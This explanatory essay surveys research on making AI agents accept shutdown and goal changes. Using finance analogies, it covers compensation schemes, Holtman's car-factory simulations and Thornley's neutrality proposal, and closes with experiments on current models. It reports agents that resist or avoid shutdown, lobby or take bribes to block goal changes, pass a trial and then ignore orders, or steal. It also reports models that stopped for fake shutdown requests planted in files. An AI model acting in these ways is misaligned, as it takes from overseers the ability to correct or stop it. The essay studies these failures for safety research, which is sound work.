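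This is partly why Armstrong recommends a quantum trigger over an event whose probability is only "a probabilistic measure of ignorance". An example of such an event is a coin that has already landed under a cup. The chance of heads is 50% only for someone who hasn't looked, and a capable AI may find a way to look.

The calculation becomes unreliable well before the probability of no press reaches zero. To find the value of its work without a press, the agent multiplies the utility of each no-press outcome by its probability, adds the results, and divides the sum by the total probability of those outcomes. If that total is one half, an error of 0.001 in the sum changes the payment by 0.002. If it is one in ten thousand, the same error changes the payment by 10, far outside the tolerance range. An agent that is almost certain to be shut down may therefore miscalculate its compensation badly.

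### Whose model sets the payment

When two people trade a claim, each prices it with their own model, and whoever is wrong bears the loss. The agent's compensation has to match only the agent's own model. Armstrong and O'Rourke extend this requirement to agents that do not choose the best available action.

In Carey's model, a more accurate compensation figure could be worse. The risky action is worth −24 on average to the person the AI serves, but the faulty version of the AI expects 28 because it counts a loss of 50 as a gain of 54. If the designers set the compensation for shutting down at the correct −24, the AI would do almost anything to avoid the button. Setting it at the mistaken 28 would offset the error exactly.

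To match the agent's model, either the designers have to find out what the agent believes or the agent has to do the calculation. Armstrong thinks people probably can't sort possible worlds into the groups his method needs, and that the AI would be much better at it. But he calls delegating the task potentially dangerous, especially while the AI is improving itself and its picture of the world. He suggests a partial check for designers who have a cruder version of the AI's utility function that they can understand. For any group of worlds they can distinguish, the average utility should be the same whichever way the random event turns out.

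That check can reveal a failure to balance the two outcomes, but not false beliefs about the world. An agent whose compensation depends on its own estimates also has a reason to inflate them. It can't do this through honest learning, which doesn't let it choose the direction in which its estimates move. But an agent that can edit its estimates could record that its work is worth 1,000 and then try to get the button pressed.

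A payment that matches the agent's beliefs perfectly still does not correct them. Carey responds to theorems showing that an AI unsure of what a person wants can expect to do no worse by departing from that person's orders than by always following them. Those theorems assume that the AI draws correct conclusions from what it sees. The faulty AI ignores recommendations because it calculates that the risky action is worth at least 2 and the safe one only 1. It also ignores an order to shut down, unless its programmers hard-code obedience. Carey expects similar failures from a mistaken starting belief or a badly chosen discount rate.

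A very large reward for shutting down would stop the faulty AI, but it would also stop an AI that works properly. In Carey's model, the person then gets nothing from either.

Another remedy is to test the agent's model before relying on it. Carey examines a proposal by Milli and colleagues in which the AI follows orders for a trial period. If its model predicts those orders accurately, it may then act on its own judgement; otherwise it keeps deferring. Carey's counterexample is an AI that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. When the person repeatedly chooses the good one, the AI's predictions appear perfect, but after the trial it always performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the AI could pass the test and then ignore shutdown orders permanently.

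Compensation would not help with an AI like this. It can offset a wrong estimate of what a shutdown is worth, but only if the AI's model distinguishes shutting down from carrying on.

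## Repeated trades and repeated shutdowns or modifications

In the option example, the buyer would pay $4.20 for one unit of the claim and $2.63 for a second. The two prices add up to the $6.83 she would pay for both at once, so a dealer gains nothing by selling her the units one at a time.

### One unit at a time

If she pays p₁ for the first unit and p₂ for the second, then

V(x, 0) = V(x − p₁, 1) = V(x − p₁ − p₂, 2).

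The block price makes the two ends of this chain equal, so it must be p₁ + p₂. The same reasoning applies to longer series of trades, including sales. If no news has arrived and she sells both units back at the lowest prices she would accept, she gets $2.63 for one and $4.20 for the other, and ends up with the money she started with.

The chain breaks if her utility function changes between trades. If her risk aversion γ doubles to 0.2 after she has paid $4.20 for one unit, she would sell it for $3.42. If γ then returns to 0.1, she would buy it back for $4.20. A dealer who takes the other side of these trades makes 78 cents per round at no risk, or about $2.35 after three rounds, although every trade seems fair to her at the time.

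### Market makers who keep nothing

*A model for a large investor trading at market indifference prices. I* (Bank and Kramkov, 2011) applies indifference pricing to market makers, the dealers who quote prices to everyone else. When a large investor places an order, the market makers share the resulting risk so that no further trade between them could help one without hurting another. The price leaves each of them with the same expected utility as before the order.

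Suppose two market makers have exponential utility with γ = 0.1, and the investor wants to buy a claim that pays $10 half the time. No traded asset moves with the claim. One market maker alone would need $6.20 to sell it. If they split the claim equally, each needs $2.81, so together they can sell it for $5.62. If one asked $6, which is 38 cents more than that, the other could win the order by asking slightly less and using part of the surplus to pay the first to share the risk. Bank and Kramkov argue that this competition pushes the price down to the lowest amount at which no market maker loses.

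So any gain from the trade goes to the investor. If the claim is worth $8 to her, she is $2.38 better off. The market makers earn 62 cents on average, which only compensates them for the risk. She can't do better by splitting her order. A second claim would cost $6.78, bringing the total to $12.40, the same as for a single order of two.

*A model for a large investor trading at market indifference prices. II* (2011), the companion paper on repeated trading, assumes that the market makers know nothing about the investor's later orders, so each price depends only on what she has traded so far. Other models assume that the market makers know her whole strategy from the start. In those models, prices under exponential utility depend only on the trades still to come.

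One worked case has a single market maker with exponential utility and a share whose value follows a simple random path. The investor's total gain is what a small investor would have made from the same holdings, minus a charge of

½ × γ × σ² × (shares held)²

per year, where σ is the share's volatility in dollars. With γ = 0.0001 and σ = $20, holding 100 shares for a year costs her $200, and holding 200 costs $800. The charge depends on how much she holds and for how long. Buying shares and selling them back immediately costs nothing, however often she does it.

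The investor also cannot make a riskless profit from the market makers. Bank and Kramkov prove that if her final gain is never negative, it must be zero. Each trade leaves the market makers' expected utilities unchanged, and these cannot fall on average between trades. If she sometimes took money from the market makers and never lost any to them, their expected utilities would have to fall. Unlike standard models of small investors, this model needs no extra restriction on trading strategies to rule out such profits.

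The result relies on idealised market makers who share the same beliefs, trade with each other instantly and do not worry that the investor may know something they don't. Real market makers also charge for their operating costs. Bank and Kramkov cite work by Bernhardt and Hughson showing that indifference can fail when an investor can split an order among market makers who must each honour their own quoted prices.

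Within the model, though, the market makers lose nothing by ignoring later orders. They judge every trade by the same utility functions, so trades that are fair one at a time are also fair as a series. An agent whose goals keep changing can lose over a series of changes even if each one is fair by the goals it has at the time.

### Switching an agent's goals back and forth

This example is derived from the definitions, not taken from a published source. An agent holds 100 units of copper, and its first goal is to have as much copper as possible at the end. It can swap copper for zinc or zinc for copper, but loses 10% each time. Its operators switch it to a second goal, under which only zinc counts. They then switch it back to copper, then to zinc again, and so on for three round trips.

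Armstrong and O'Rourke define their corrective reward for a single change at a set time, but here the agent receives one at every switch. At the first switch, the agent could have kept 100 units of copper and can now get 90 of zinc, so the corrective reward is 10. At the second, it could have kept 90 of zinc and can now get 81 of copper, so the corrective reward is 9.

| Switch | New goal | Units after the swap | Corrections so far | Agent's score |
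|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Copper | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | Zinc | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | Copper | 81 | 19 | 100 |
| 3 | Zinc | 72.9 | 27.1 | 100 |
| 4 | Copper | 65.6 | 34.4 | 100 |
| 5 | Zinc | 59.0 | 41.0 | 100 |
| 6 | Copper | 53.1 | 46.9 | 100 |

After three round trips the agent has the goal it started with and little more than half the copper, but its score has not changed, so it has no reason to avoid the loss. If it gave up one unit of copper to prevent all the switches, its score would fall to 99, so it would let them happen.

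It also has no reason to keep its copper until the first goal returns, even if it knows the operators' whole schedule. Suppose it must swap immediately after a switch or not at all. If it keeps its 100 units of copper through the first switch, it can get no zinc. The correction at the second switch is then 0 − 100 = −100, and its score is 100 + 10 − 100 = 10, compared with 100 if it had swapped both times. If it could instead delay the swap at no cost, waiting would also score 100, and it would be indifferent between waiting and swapping immediately.

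An agent without corrections would keep all 100 units if it knew the schedule and was scored only on its final goal. But if its operators planned to switch it to zinc permanently, it would give up almost 10 units to stop them. As with the machines that ignored the shutdown command, the corrections remove an agent's motive to avoid waste along with its motive to interfere.

If the operators really need zinc, losing 10 units to get it may be worthwhile. The loss is harder to justify if they switch goals by mistake or for a short test. A human assistant who expected the old instructions back the next day would probably wait, or at least ask. If the 10% is a dealer's fee, the dealer gains from every switch and has a reason to persuade the operators to switch more often, like the dealer who traded with the investor whenever her risk aversion changed.

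Repeated switches also create a problem for Armstrong and O'Rourke's suggestion of setting the correction slightly too high. If each correction cancels only 99% of what the agent expects under its new goal, the agent gains 1% of that amount at every switch. By switching every time, it would finish with a score of 104.2 and 53.1 units of copper. If it can influence its operators, it has a reason to get its goals switched as often as possible.

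### Holtman's car factory

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) gives a proof for agents whose goals people can change any number of times. Authorised people upload new reward functions through the agent's input terminal. The agent's built-in reward uses the latest upload and, whenever the upload changes, adds a balancing term that works like the corrective reward. Without this term, the agent would have an incentive to manipulate people into uploading a function that gave it a huge reward at every step.

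Holtman proves that the agent always takes the action it would take if its current goal were never going to change. This holds for every world his model can describe, as long as the terminal correctly reports the current and previous goals. So in the copper example, whatever its numbers, the agent will swap whenever an agent that would always value zinc would, even if somebody is about to change its goal back. In a second result, Holtman shows that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the terminal's future signals, if the terminal is also suitably isolated from the rest of the world.

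Holtman tests the design in a simulated car factory that runs for 25 steps. At each step the agent can build ten cars, and it earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric one. After the sixth step, people decide they no longer want petrol cars, and the reward for building one becomes −2. The agent can delay this decision by building nine cars instead of ten and spending the rest of its resources on lobbying. Without the balancing term, it lobbies whenever lobbying has any effect, and if its lobbying is powerful enough, the change never comes. With the term, it doesn't lobby at any of the eight levels of lobbying power Holtman tried.

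The people in these simulations change the agent's goal only once. Holtman discusses a second change but does not simulate it. If people later decide they want petrol cars after all, the agent will not stop them from changing the goal back, even if that makes runaway global warming more likely. He designed the agent to leave people in control, even when they make mistakes.

An earlier paper, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019), uses the same factory to show what the agent neglects. In one run, the agent can stop production for a step to build an improved line that makes twice as many petrol cars. It does so at step 6, just before people press the button that ends petrol production, and never uses the new line. In another run, the equipment for making electric cars will be disabled at step 10 unless the agent builds one car fewer at step 3. The agent builds the car anyway,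 so after the button press it makes electric cars for three steps and then nothing for the rest of the run.

Holtman fixes the second failure with a penalty of 10,000 that applies whenever the agent's prospects under its later goal fall below a fixed minimum. The agent then protects the equipment. The penalty does not depend on when the press happens, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby. A similar rule would limit the losses in the copper example. If the agent always had to keep at least 60 units attainable under each goal, it would swap everything at the first three switches and hold back some zinc at the fourth. That would prevent ruin, but the agent would still not consider whether a swap was about to be undone.

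Someone else may also try to change the agent. In one simulation, a visitor offers the agent petrol cars to delete the correction from its reward function. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then starts lobbying. An extra penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function raises the necessary bribe to about 5,000 cars. But an agent with such a large penalty will also give two cars to anyone who threatens to change the function, even if the threat is not very credible.

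Holtman says his 2019 agents satisfy all five desiderata that Soares and colleagues proposed. For the fourth, which concerns subagents, he relies on an expectation that advanced agents will usually prefer to build machines they can still control, which is weaker support than a proof. Without the penalty for poor later prospects, his simulated agent is indifferent between a second production line that can be stopped and one that can't. His 2020 paper still lists unstoppable subagents as a concern, along with agents that dismantle equipment their current goal doesn't need. An agent that expects to be given new goals should probably keep such equipment.

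The simulated agent knows exactly how its world works and calculates the best plan. The simulations are therefore useful for checking the mathematics and finding unexpected behaviour, but they provide little evidence about agents that have to learn.

### Interrupting an agent that is still learning

Reinforcement learning agents learn from the rewards that follow their actions, so repeated interruptions can change what they learn. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person then has to shut it down and carry it in. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

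Their first step is to make an interruption look like the robot's own choice. When someone presses the button, a substitute policy takes over the robot's actions for a while, but what the robot observes and the rewards it can earn stay the same. An interruption has three parts:

- a rule for when to interrupt, such as when the robot nears a cliff or an operator sends a signal;
- a probability θ that the interruption takes effect when the rule calls for it;
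- the substitute policy, which might simply be to stop moving.

An agent is safely interruptible if, for any such rule and any substitute policy, θ can rise towards 1 over time without spoiling what the agent learns. This means that if the interruptions stopped, the agent would, in the long run, behave as well as the best never-interrupted agent. The strong version of the definition requires the gap in performance between the two to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time.

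Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in situation s. After each action, it moves the estimate towards

r + d × (the highest Q of any action in the next situation),

where r is the reward just received and d is a discount on later rewards. Another standard algorithm, Sarsa, uses the Q of the action that the agent actually takes next.

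In a simplified version of the warehouse, the best next action outside is worth 1, a shutdown there is worth 0, and staying indoors is worth 0.6. People interrupt half of the trips outside. Without discounting, Q-learning values going outside at 1 because it uses the value of the best next action. Sarsa includes the forced shutdowns in its estimate, so it values going outside at 0.5, less than staying indoors. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense and that Sarsa is not safely interruptible even in the weak sense.

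Sarsa needs only a small change, which is to update its estimates using an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one it was forced to take. The value of going outside then returns to 1 as the agent learns to choose well there. Arbital's article on utility indifference notes that this resembles a compensating reward, since the update treats an interrupted agent as if it had received what it would normally have expected.

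The proofs for both algorithms assume a finite world in which the agent can always get from any situation to any other. They also require the agent to try every action in every situation infinitely often. Interruptions that always succeed could prevent this. For example, a robot that people always stopped at the same door would never learn what was behind it. The button therefore has to fail at random. One schedule that satisfies the proofs sets the chance of failure at step t to 1/log t, which is still about 7% after a million steps and 5% after a billion. The designers can multiply this chance by a small constant, but then the agent explores more slowly. An operator can also hold the button down, which gives it a new chance to work at each step. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the chance of failure could fall faster.

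"Safely Interruptible Agents" extends the weak version of the result to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic world a computer could simulate, although no real computer could run the agent. The paper leaves open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action, can easily be made safely interruptible. This gap is significant because developers commonly train language models with such methods.

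None of these agents plans around its interruptions. Another of Orseau and Armstrong's theorems concerns agents that do. In their example, an agent can stay where nobody interrupts it and earn 0.9 at every step, or go where people may interrupt it and earn 1 at every step. Each step's reward counts half as much as the one before, so staying is worth 1.8 and going would be worth 2 without interruptions. If people interrupt at least half the time, going is worth at most 1.75. An agent that takes this into account stays for good and is never interrupted, but its plan is always worth 0.2 less than the best plan would be without interruptions.

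Arbital's article makes the broader criticism that the theorem covers only agents that do not reflect on or modify themselves. Q-learning is easy to interrupt because it "cannot conceive of being interrupted", and a more general AI is unlikely to have that limitation. This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a guide to more capable agents, though it does not affect the result for Q-learning.

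Holtman's agent doesn't need the blind spot. It can predict exactly when a press will come, but the balancing term stops it from using the prediction to delay the press. His 2020 paper also combines the safety layer with machine learning. That design is intended to have the safety properties as soon as it is switched on, whereas Orseau and Armstrong's guarantees apply only in the long run.

Both approaches leave an agent unprepared for interruptions it could have expected. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that people stop for an hour every night at 2 a.m. The robot should not resist, but it should finish its task or put down what it is carrying before it is stopped. They think preparing for scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

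## An agent with no preference between early and late shutdown

Compensation aims to make the agent indifferent to whether the shutdown button is pressed, but a small error in a fixed amount of compensation can make the agent prefer one outcome. An agent might instead have no preference between shutting down early and shutting down late. Such a lack of preference differs from indifference and can be much harder to disrupt.

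### Two ways to lack a preference

Someone offered a choice of two $10 notes is indifferent between them, but would prefer either one if a penny were added to it. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may also be unable to say which is better, but an extra $100 a year for the law job probably won't help her decide. Thornley calls the second case a preferential gap. Any improvement to one option, however small, ends indifference, whereas a preferential gap remains after some improvements. Anyone with a preferential gap has incomplete preferences. No single utility function can represent them, because it would assign each option a number, and the options would then be either ranked or exactly equal.

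In the running example, the agent expects a payoff of 10 from its work and 10 from a shutdown. If interfering with the button didn't reduce its payoff, raising the shutdown payoff to 10.01 would be enough to make the agent try to get the button pressed. An agent with a wide enough preferential gap between the two outcomes would still have no preference if the shutdown payoff were 9 or 11.

### Prices at which an investor does not trade

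The investor who would buy the claim on the untraded asset for at most $4.20 and sell it for at least $5.80 does nothing at $5 because she prefers her current position to either trade. Her inaction is therefore not a preferential gap, though it looks like one. Her two prices differ because buying takes her from no claims to holding one, while selling takes her from none to owing one. If somebody gave her the claim, she would sell it for anything above $4.20, so at $5 she prefers the cash whether or not she starts with the claim.

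The economist Truman Bewley developed a theory of choice under uncertainty, first circulated in 1986, in which there is a real gap between the prices at which an investor will buy and sell. His investor has a set of probabilities instead of one, and she prefers an option only if its expected utility is higher under all of them. Suppose that she is not averse to risk and that a claim pays $10 with a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. She will buy the claim below $4, but once she owns it she will sell only above $6. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that she keeps what she has unless something else is better under every probability. At $5 she therefore keeps the claim if she owns it and the cash if she doesn't, and she would do the same if the price fell to $4.90.

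An investor who judges by the worst case has the same range, $4 to $6, when she starts without the claim. But if she already owned the claim, she would sell it for anything above $4, because her preferences are complete. In the two-model example, the agent that interfered with its button only if both models favoured doing so followed Bewley's rule, and its starting position was to leave the button alone.

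Incomplete markets produce a similar range, such as the $0 to $6.67 at which the option could trade when the share had three possible values. It follows from the definitions that an investor who applied Bewley's rule to the whole set of pricing measures would have a preferential gap over exactly that range.

### Three theorems about preferences and the button

In a 2024 paper, Thornley shows why incomplete preferences might matter for shutdown. The paper's three theorems cover a wider class of agents than the expected-utility maximisers Soares and colleagues studied.

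In the first, an agent can leave its button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the probability of a press. The theorem assumes that:

1. the agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available;
2. it thinks at least one step ahead;
3. it does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to manipulate the button;
4. it is indifferent to shifts of probability between outcomes it is indifferent between;
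5. its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z;
6. it prefers a higher chance of the outcome it prefers.

The agent's three actions differ only in how likely they make a press of the shutdown button, so it chooses the one that makes its preferred outcome most likely. If it prefers what happens when the button is not pressed, it will reliably try to prevent a press, and if it prefers what happens when the button is pressed, it will try to cause one.

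Designers might try to make the third assumption false by training the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts that they could rely on this, because they couldn't tell whether the agent had learned a general aversion or had only learned to avoid specific kinds of tampering. An aversion that held in training might also fail when the agent had more to gain from tampering.

The second theorem keeps the first and fifth assumptions and adds completeness, which rules out preferential gaps. If such an agent lacks a preference between X and Y, it must prefer anything better than X to Y. Suppose its job is to discover facts, and it can find zero to five in either a short run or a long one. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run, the agent can lack a preference in at most six. In at least 30 pairs it prefers one run to the other, and by the first theorem it will act on that preference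 if it can.

The third theorem covers cases in which the agent must give up some utility to manipulate the button. It assumes completeness, transitivity, the first assumption above, and indifference between runs with the same utility at every step and the same shutdown time. Under these assumptions, an agent willing to give up something now for more later will in some cases give up something now to prevent or cause a later press. For example, a fact-finder patient enough to prefer 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first would give up all 50 to avoid a shutdown that stopped it finding the 101. More patient agents will give up more. Designers could make the agent impatient, but that would also make it less useful.

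Any solution must violate at least one of these assumptions. Thornley notes that Armstrong's agents violate the first, because their correction varies to keep them indifferent to whether the shutdown button is pressed. The remaining assumption that a solution could violate is completeness.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is the sequence of what the agent does and what happens to it, and its length is the time until shutdown. A fact-finding agent of this kind prefers finding five facts to finding four if both trajectories are the same length. It has no preference between a short trajectory with five facts and a long one with none, and adding a fact to either doesn't create a preference.

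Given a direct choice between two lengths, the agent picks at random. Thornley argues that this would not lead a competent agent to resist shutdown at random outside training, because it is never certain how long it will run and so never has such a direct choice. If it gave some length a probability of zero, no later evidence could change its mind, and it might bet everything it had against that length. Every length should therefore remain possible whichever action it takes, with only the probabilities differing between actions. Equivalent measures in finance likewise agree on which events are possible and can differ only in the probabilities they assign.

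The next step is to extend the condition from certain outcomes to uncertain ones. Thornley proves that, with three further assumptions, the agent has preferences only between lotteries that make the same lengths possible. The difficult case is a pair of lotteries that share some lengths but not all. Suppose three states of the world are equally likely, and the agent's options earn these amounts:

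| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

An agent whose preferences never run in circles, and that treats similar cases alike, must lack a preference between A and B, even though A is better in the first two states and the agent has no preference in the third. If it preferred A to B on these grounds, it would also prefer B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F, and F to A, which is a circle. It must therefore lack a preference in all of these cases. With larger tables, the same argument covers options that are better in nearly every state. Under the third assumption, which applies to lotteries that share no lengths, an agent prefers one lottery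 to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.

Thornley then assumes that an agent won't give anything up to change the odds between outcomes it has no preference between. For example, if an ice cream shop chose flavours by spinning a wheel, a customer with no preference among the flavours wouldn't bribe the owner to bias it. Applying this assumption to lengths gives a condition called Neutrality, under which the agent takes one action over another if the first is at least as good for every length and better for some length, regardless of how the two actions change the odds of each length.

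In the running example, blocking or seeking a press costs 1 if nobody presses the button. Let the short run end in a press and the long run continue without one:

| Action | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | c | 10 |
| Blocks the press | c | 9 |
| Seeks the press | c | 9 |

The neutral agent leaves the button alone whatever the shutdown payoff c is, whereas an ordinary maximiser stopped the button from being pressed when c was 0 and tried to get it pressed when c was 20. The designers therefore no longer need to estimate the value of the agent's work or set a payment to match it.

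This kind of reasoning can lead people to bad decisions. In an example that Thornley takes from the philosopher James Joyce, a shady character asks for $10 to protect a parked car. Whether or not the windshield is smashed, the driver would be $10 better off not having paid. But the driver should pay, because paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely and an intact windshield is worth more than $10. The neutral agent has no corresponding preference for a long run over a short one.

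### Adding up the lengths

Neutrality gives no answer when one action is better for short runs and another for long runs. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 immediately, or earn nothing at first and $3 at the next step if it is still running. It would be of little use if it couldn't choose the investment. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent takes the action with the highest total

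u₁ + u₂ + … ,

where each u is the action's expected utility given one particular length. The quick dollar scores 1 for the short run and 1 for the long run, a total of 2. The investment scores 0 and 3, so the agent invests. The probabilities of the two lengths don't appear in the sum.

Adding these utilities requires a common scale, which the designers set by training the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries. The first gives an even chance of a short run with $1 or a long run with nothing, and the second gives an even chance of a short run with nothing or a long run with $1. A dollar then counts the same in a short run as in a long one. If the designers want the agent to act as if short runs were half as likely as long ones, they can make $1 in a short run count as much as 50 cents in a long one.

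The proof uses this scale to move utility between lengths. If action X has a higher total than action Y, Thornley takes a slightly worse version of X and shifts utility from one length to another until the result is at least as good as Y at every length and better at one. The agent is indifferent to each shift and, by Neutrality, prefers the final result to Y. By transitivity, it therefore prefers X to Y. The proof also requires a weak form of the usual rule that two equally good lotteries remain equally good when each is mixed with the same third lottery.

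The resulting agent has complete preferences over all the choices it will face in use. Its preferential gaps matter only because training on them teaches it to ignore the odds. It follows from the two definitions that its formula has the same form as the fixed weights discussed earlier, so the agent shares some of that method's weaknesses.

### Resistance and recklessness

The neutral agent won't try to change when its shutdown button is pressed if resisting uses up resources that, however long it runs before shutdown, it could have used for its goals. Thornley thinks this condition almost always holds and discusses two exceptions.

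In the first, an agent builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its shutdown button. The agent isn't trying to resist shutdown, so several separate ways of shutting it down should be enough protection. Carey's AI, which found a use for the button's parts, is similar.

In the second example, the agent treats successful resistance as evidence of its own power. Suppose that if it cooperates, it makes 1 paperclip before an early shutdown or 3 in a longer run. If it resists, it makes none before an early shutdown but expects to make 10 in a longer run, because surviving would show that it was powerful. The totals are 4 for cooperating and 10 for resisting, so it resists. Thornley replies that surviving with very little effort would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In the paper's numbers, this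 low-effort attempt raises its chance of avoiding an early shutdown from 10% to only 10.01%. The reply is plausible, but an agent that knew of an effective method requiring little effort would be more dangerous than the example suggests.

An agent that ignores the odds of shutdown can also be reckless. Thornley describes one that can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. Either way, it will then earn another $100 unless it is shut down first. The chance of shutdown is 1% if it works honestly and 99% if it steals. Theft pays a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down, so the neutral agent steals, although its user can expect $100 from honest work and only $3 from theft.

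Thornley accepts this drawback but argues that it is limited. The agent lets people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to count theft as a loss. They would need to get only its neutrality right on the first attempt and could correct its other goals over time. This is an advantage over an agent that resists correction, provided that people notice the theft and can undo any damage it does.

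### Bets on the time of shutdown

The same rule gives mixed results on the earlier bets. With equal weights on the two lengths, the agent values a contract that pays $1 on a press at 50 cents, whatever the real chance of a press. If that chance is 90%, the agent will sell the contract for 51 cents, even though it will cost its operators 90 cents on average. The compensated agent would have sold it for one cent. Designers can choose a better weight than one half, but the weight can't change in response to new information about the chance of a press.

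In Audere's story of the courier and the two kings, an agent with equal weights chooses a bet that is really worth 0.1 over bets worth 0.8. Neutrality closely resembles the condition Audere calls weak indifference, so Audere's proof implies that the agent must give up sane bets in some cases.

A market in press contracts would also give the agent a reason to alarm its programmers again. If alarming them raised the price from 50 to 90 cents, an agent selling 100 contracts would be better off by 40 after a press and by 39 without one. Neutrality would then favour alarming them, because the agent would gain whether shutdown came early or late.

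### Preparing for shutdown

Unlike Armstrong's and Holtman's designs, the neutral agent does not act as if shutdown were impossible, which Thornley counts as an advantage. In the building-site example, each program gets the same score under equal weights as it did under causal indifference, so the agent would write the obedient code.

That result depends on the agent's preferences among short runs. If the agent cares only about paperclips, machines that keep making them after it shuts down improve both short and long runs, so it has strong reason to write the fast code. On subagents, Thornley replies that the easiest way for an agent to get help is to copy itself, and that its copies will be neutral too. Producing a capable helper that wasn't neutral would probably require separate training, which people could watch for. This argument is more convincing for helpers as sophisticated as the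 agent than for construction machinery, since it is easy to write a program that ignores a stop command.

The agent also has no reason to use resources to repair its shutdown button, because a repair only makes early shutdown more likely and the agent won't give anything up to change those odds. Thornley's 2024 paper treats willingness to repair the button as part of corrigibility, as Soares and colleagues define it, but not as part of being shutdownable.

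Damage other than shutdown is different, because Thornley suggests measuring the length of a robot's run by when a specific shutdown signal arrives. Being hit by a car doesn't change when that signal arrives, so a neutral robot will wait for the road to clear.

### Good news and money pumps

Like the compensated agent, the neutral agent can gain by linking shutdown to the news. Thornley gives an example in which an agent earns $1 at each of its first two steps. At the first step, it learns from a coin toss whether the third would bring $3 or nothing. If the news is good, people will probably shut it down before the third step. It can build a robot in advance that makes this shutdown less likely. Among the runs that reach the end, the robot raises average earnings from $2.50 to $3.33, so the agent builds it if it is free. If the robot costs $1, building it lowers the agent's total from 4.50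 to 3.33, so the agent doesn't build it.

Thornley argues that such schemes are unlikely to cause much trouble:

- The agent has to bind itself in advance. Once it has seen the coin, it won't pay to resist.
- Binding itself uses resources.
- It will choose the cheapest method, which will probably be one that people can see.
- Its best plan is usually to shut itself down at once on all but the very best news, which is fairly harmless.

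The second point is weaker than it looks, because the cost must rise in proportion to the stakes to deter the agent. In the coin example, the agent would build the robot if it cost up to about 42 cents. If the prize were $3 million instead of $3, the agent would pay up to about $417,000. The plan in the last point would also make the agent nearly useless, since the agent would seldom run long enough to finish anything.

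Incomplete preferences could also leave an agent open to exploitation. Suppose an agent prefers A⁺ to A but has no preference between either of them and B. It might swap A⁺ for B and then B for A, ending up with something worse than it started with. An agent could avoid this by refusing any option worse than one it had already given up. The neutral agent is also protected because it has complete preferences over the choices it faces in deployment.

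The agent can be exploited in a different way, though. Before the coin toss it may prefer a plan that resists shutdown after good news, and after the toss it may prefer to abandon that plan. A trader could charge it once to adopt the plan and again to drop it, unless it anticipated the second trade. The investor whose risk aversion changed between dates had the same time-consistency problem. Thornley acknowledges that the threat of such losses might lead an agent to change its own preferences so that it resists shutdown. The reply is again that such changes would be difficult and require resources, and that the easiest way to make them would probably be visible.

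### Training agents to mix lengths

Armstrong and Holtman specify a utility function but don't say how to train an agent to have it. Thornley's proposal includes a training method. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), by Thornley, Roman and colleagues, tests the method on simple agents in gridworlds, which are small simulated mazes. The reward function gives an agent less reward each time it repeats a run length. The agent therefore does best by varying the length at random while still pursuing its goal well at each length, and the trained agents learned to do both.

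A later paper, *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, continues this work. It describes Neutrality as "theorized" to keep agents from resisting shutdown. This caution is justified because the training rewards choosing lengths at random in a maze, and whether a capable agent would then refuse to give anything up to influence its own shutdown depends on the further assumptions in the proof.

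Thorstad objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem, including this line of work, impose a high "safety tax" by reducing performance. The theft example shows how this could happen: an agent that ignores the odds of shutdown loses $97 of its user's expected earnings. Whether the lost performance is worth accepting depends partly on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without these solutions.

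### Asking current models to stop

Thorstad reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Instructing the models to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling them that shutdown took priority over every other instruction cut Grok 4's rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Unclear instructions therefore seem to account for much of the original result.

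ShutdownMod gave its models a way to check who had sent a request. Biyani and colleagues also ran trials without that check, and they hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks:

| Model | Did not comply, with check | Did not comply, without check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
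| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

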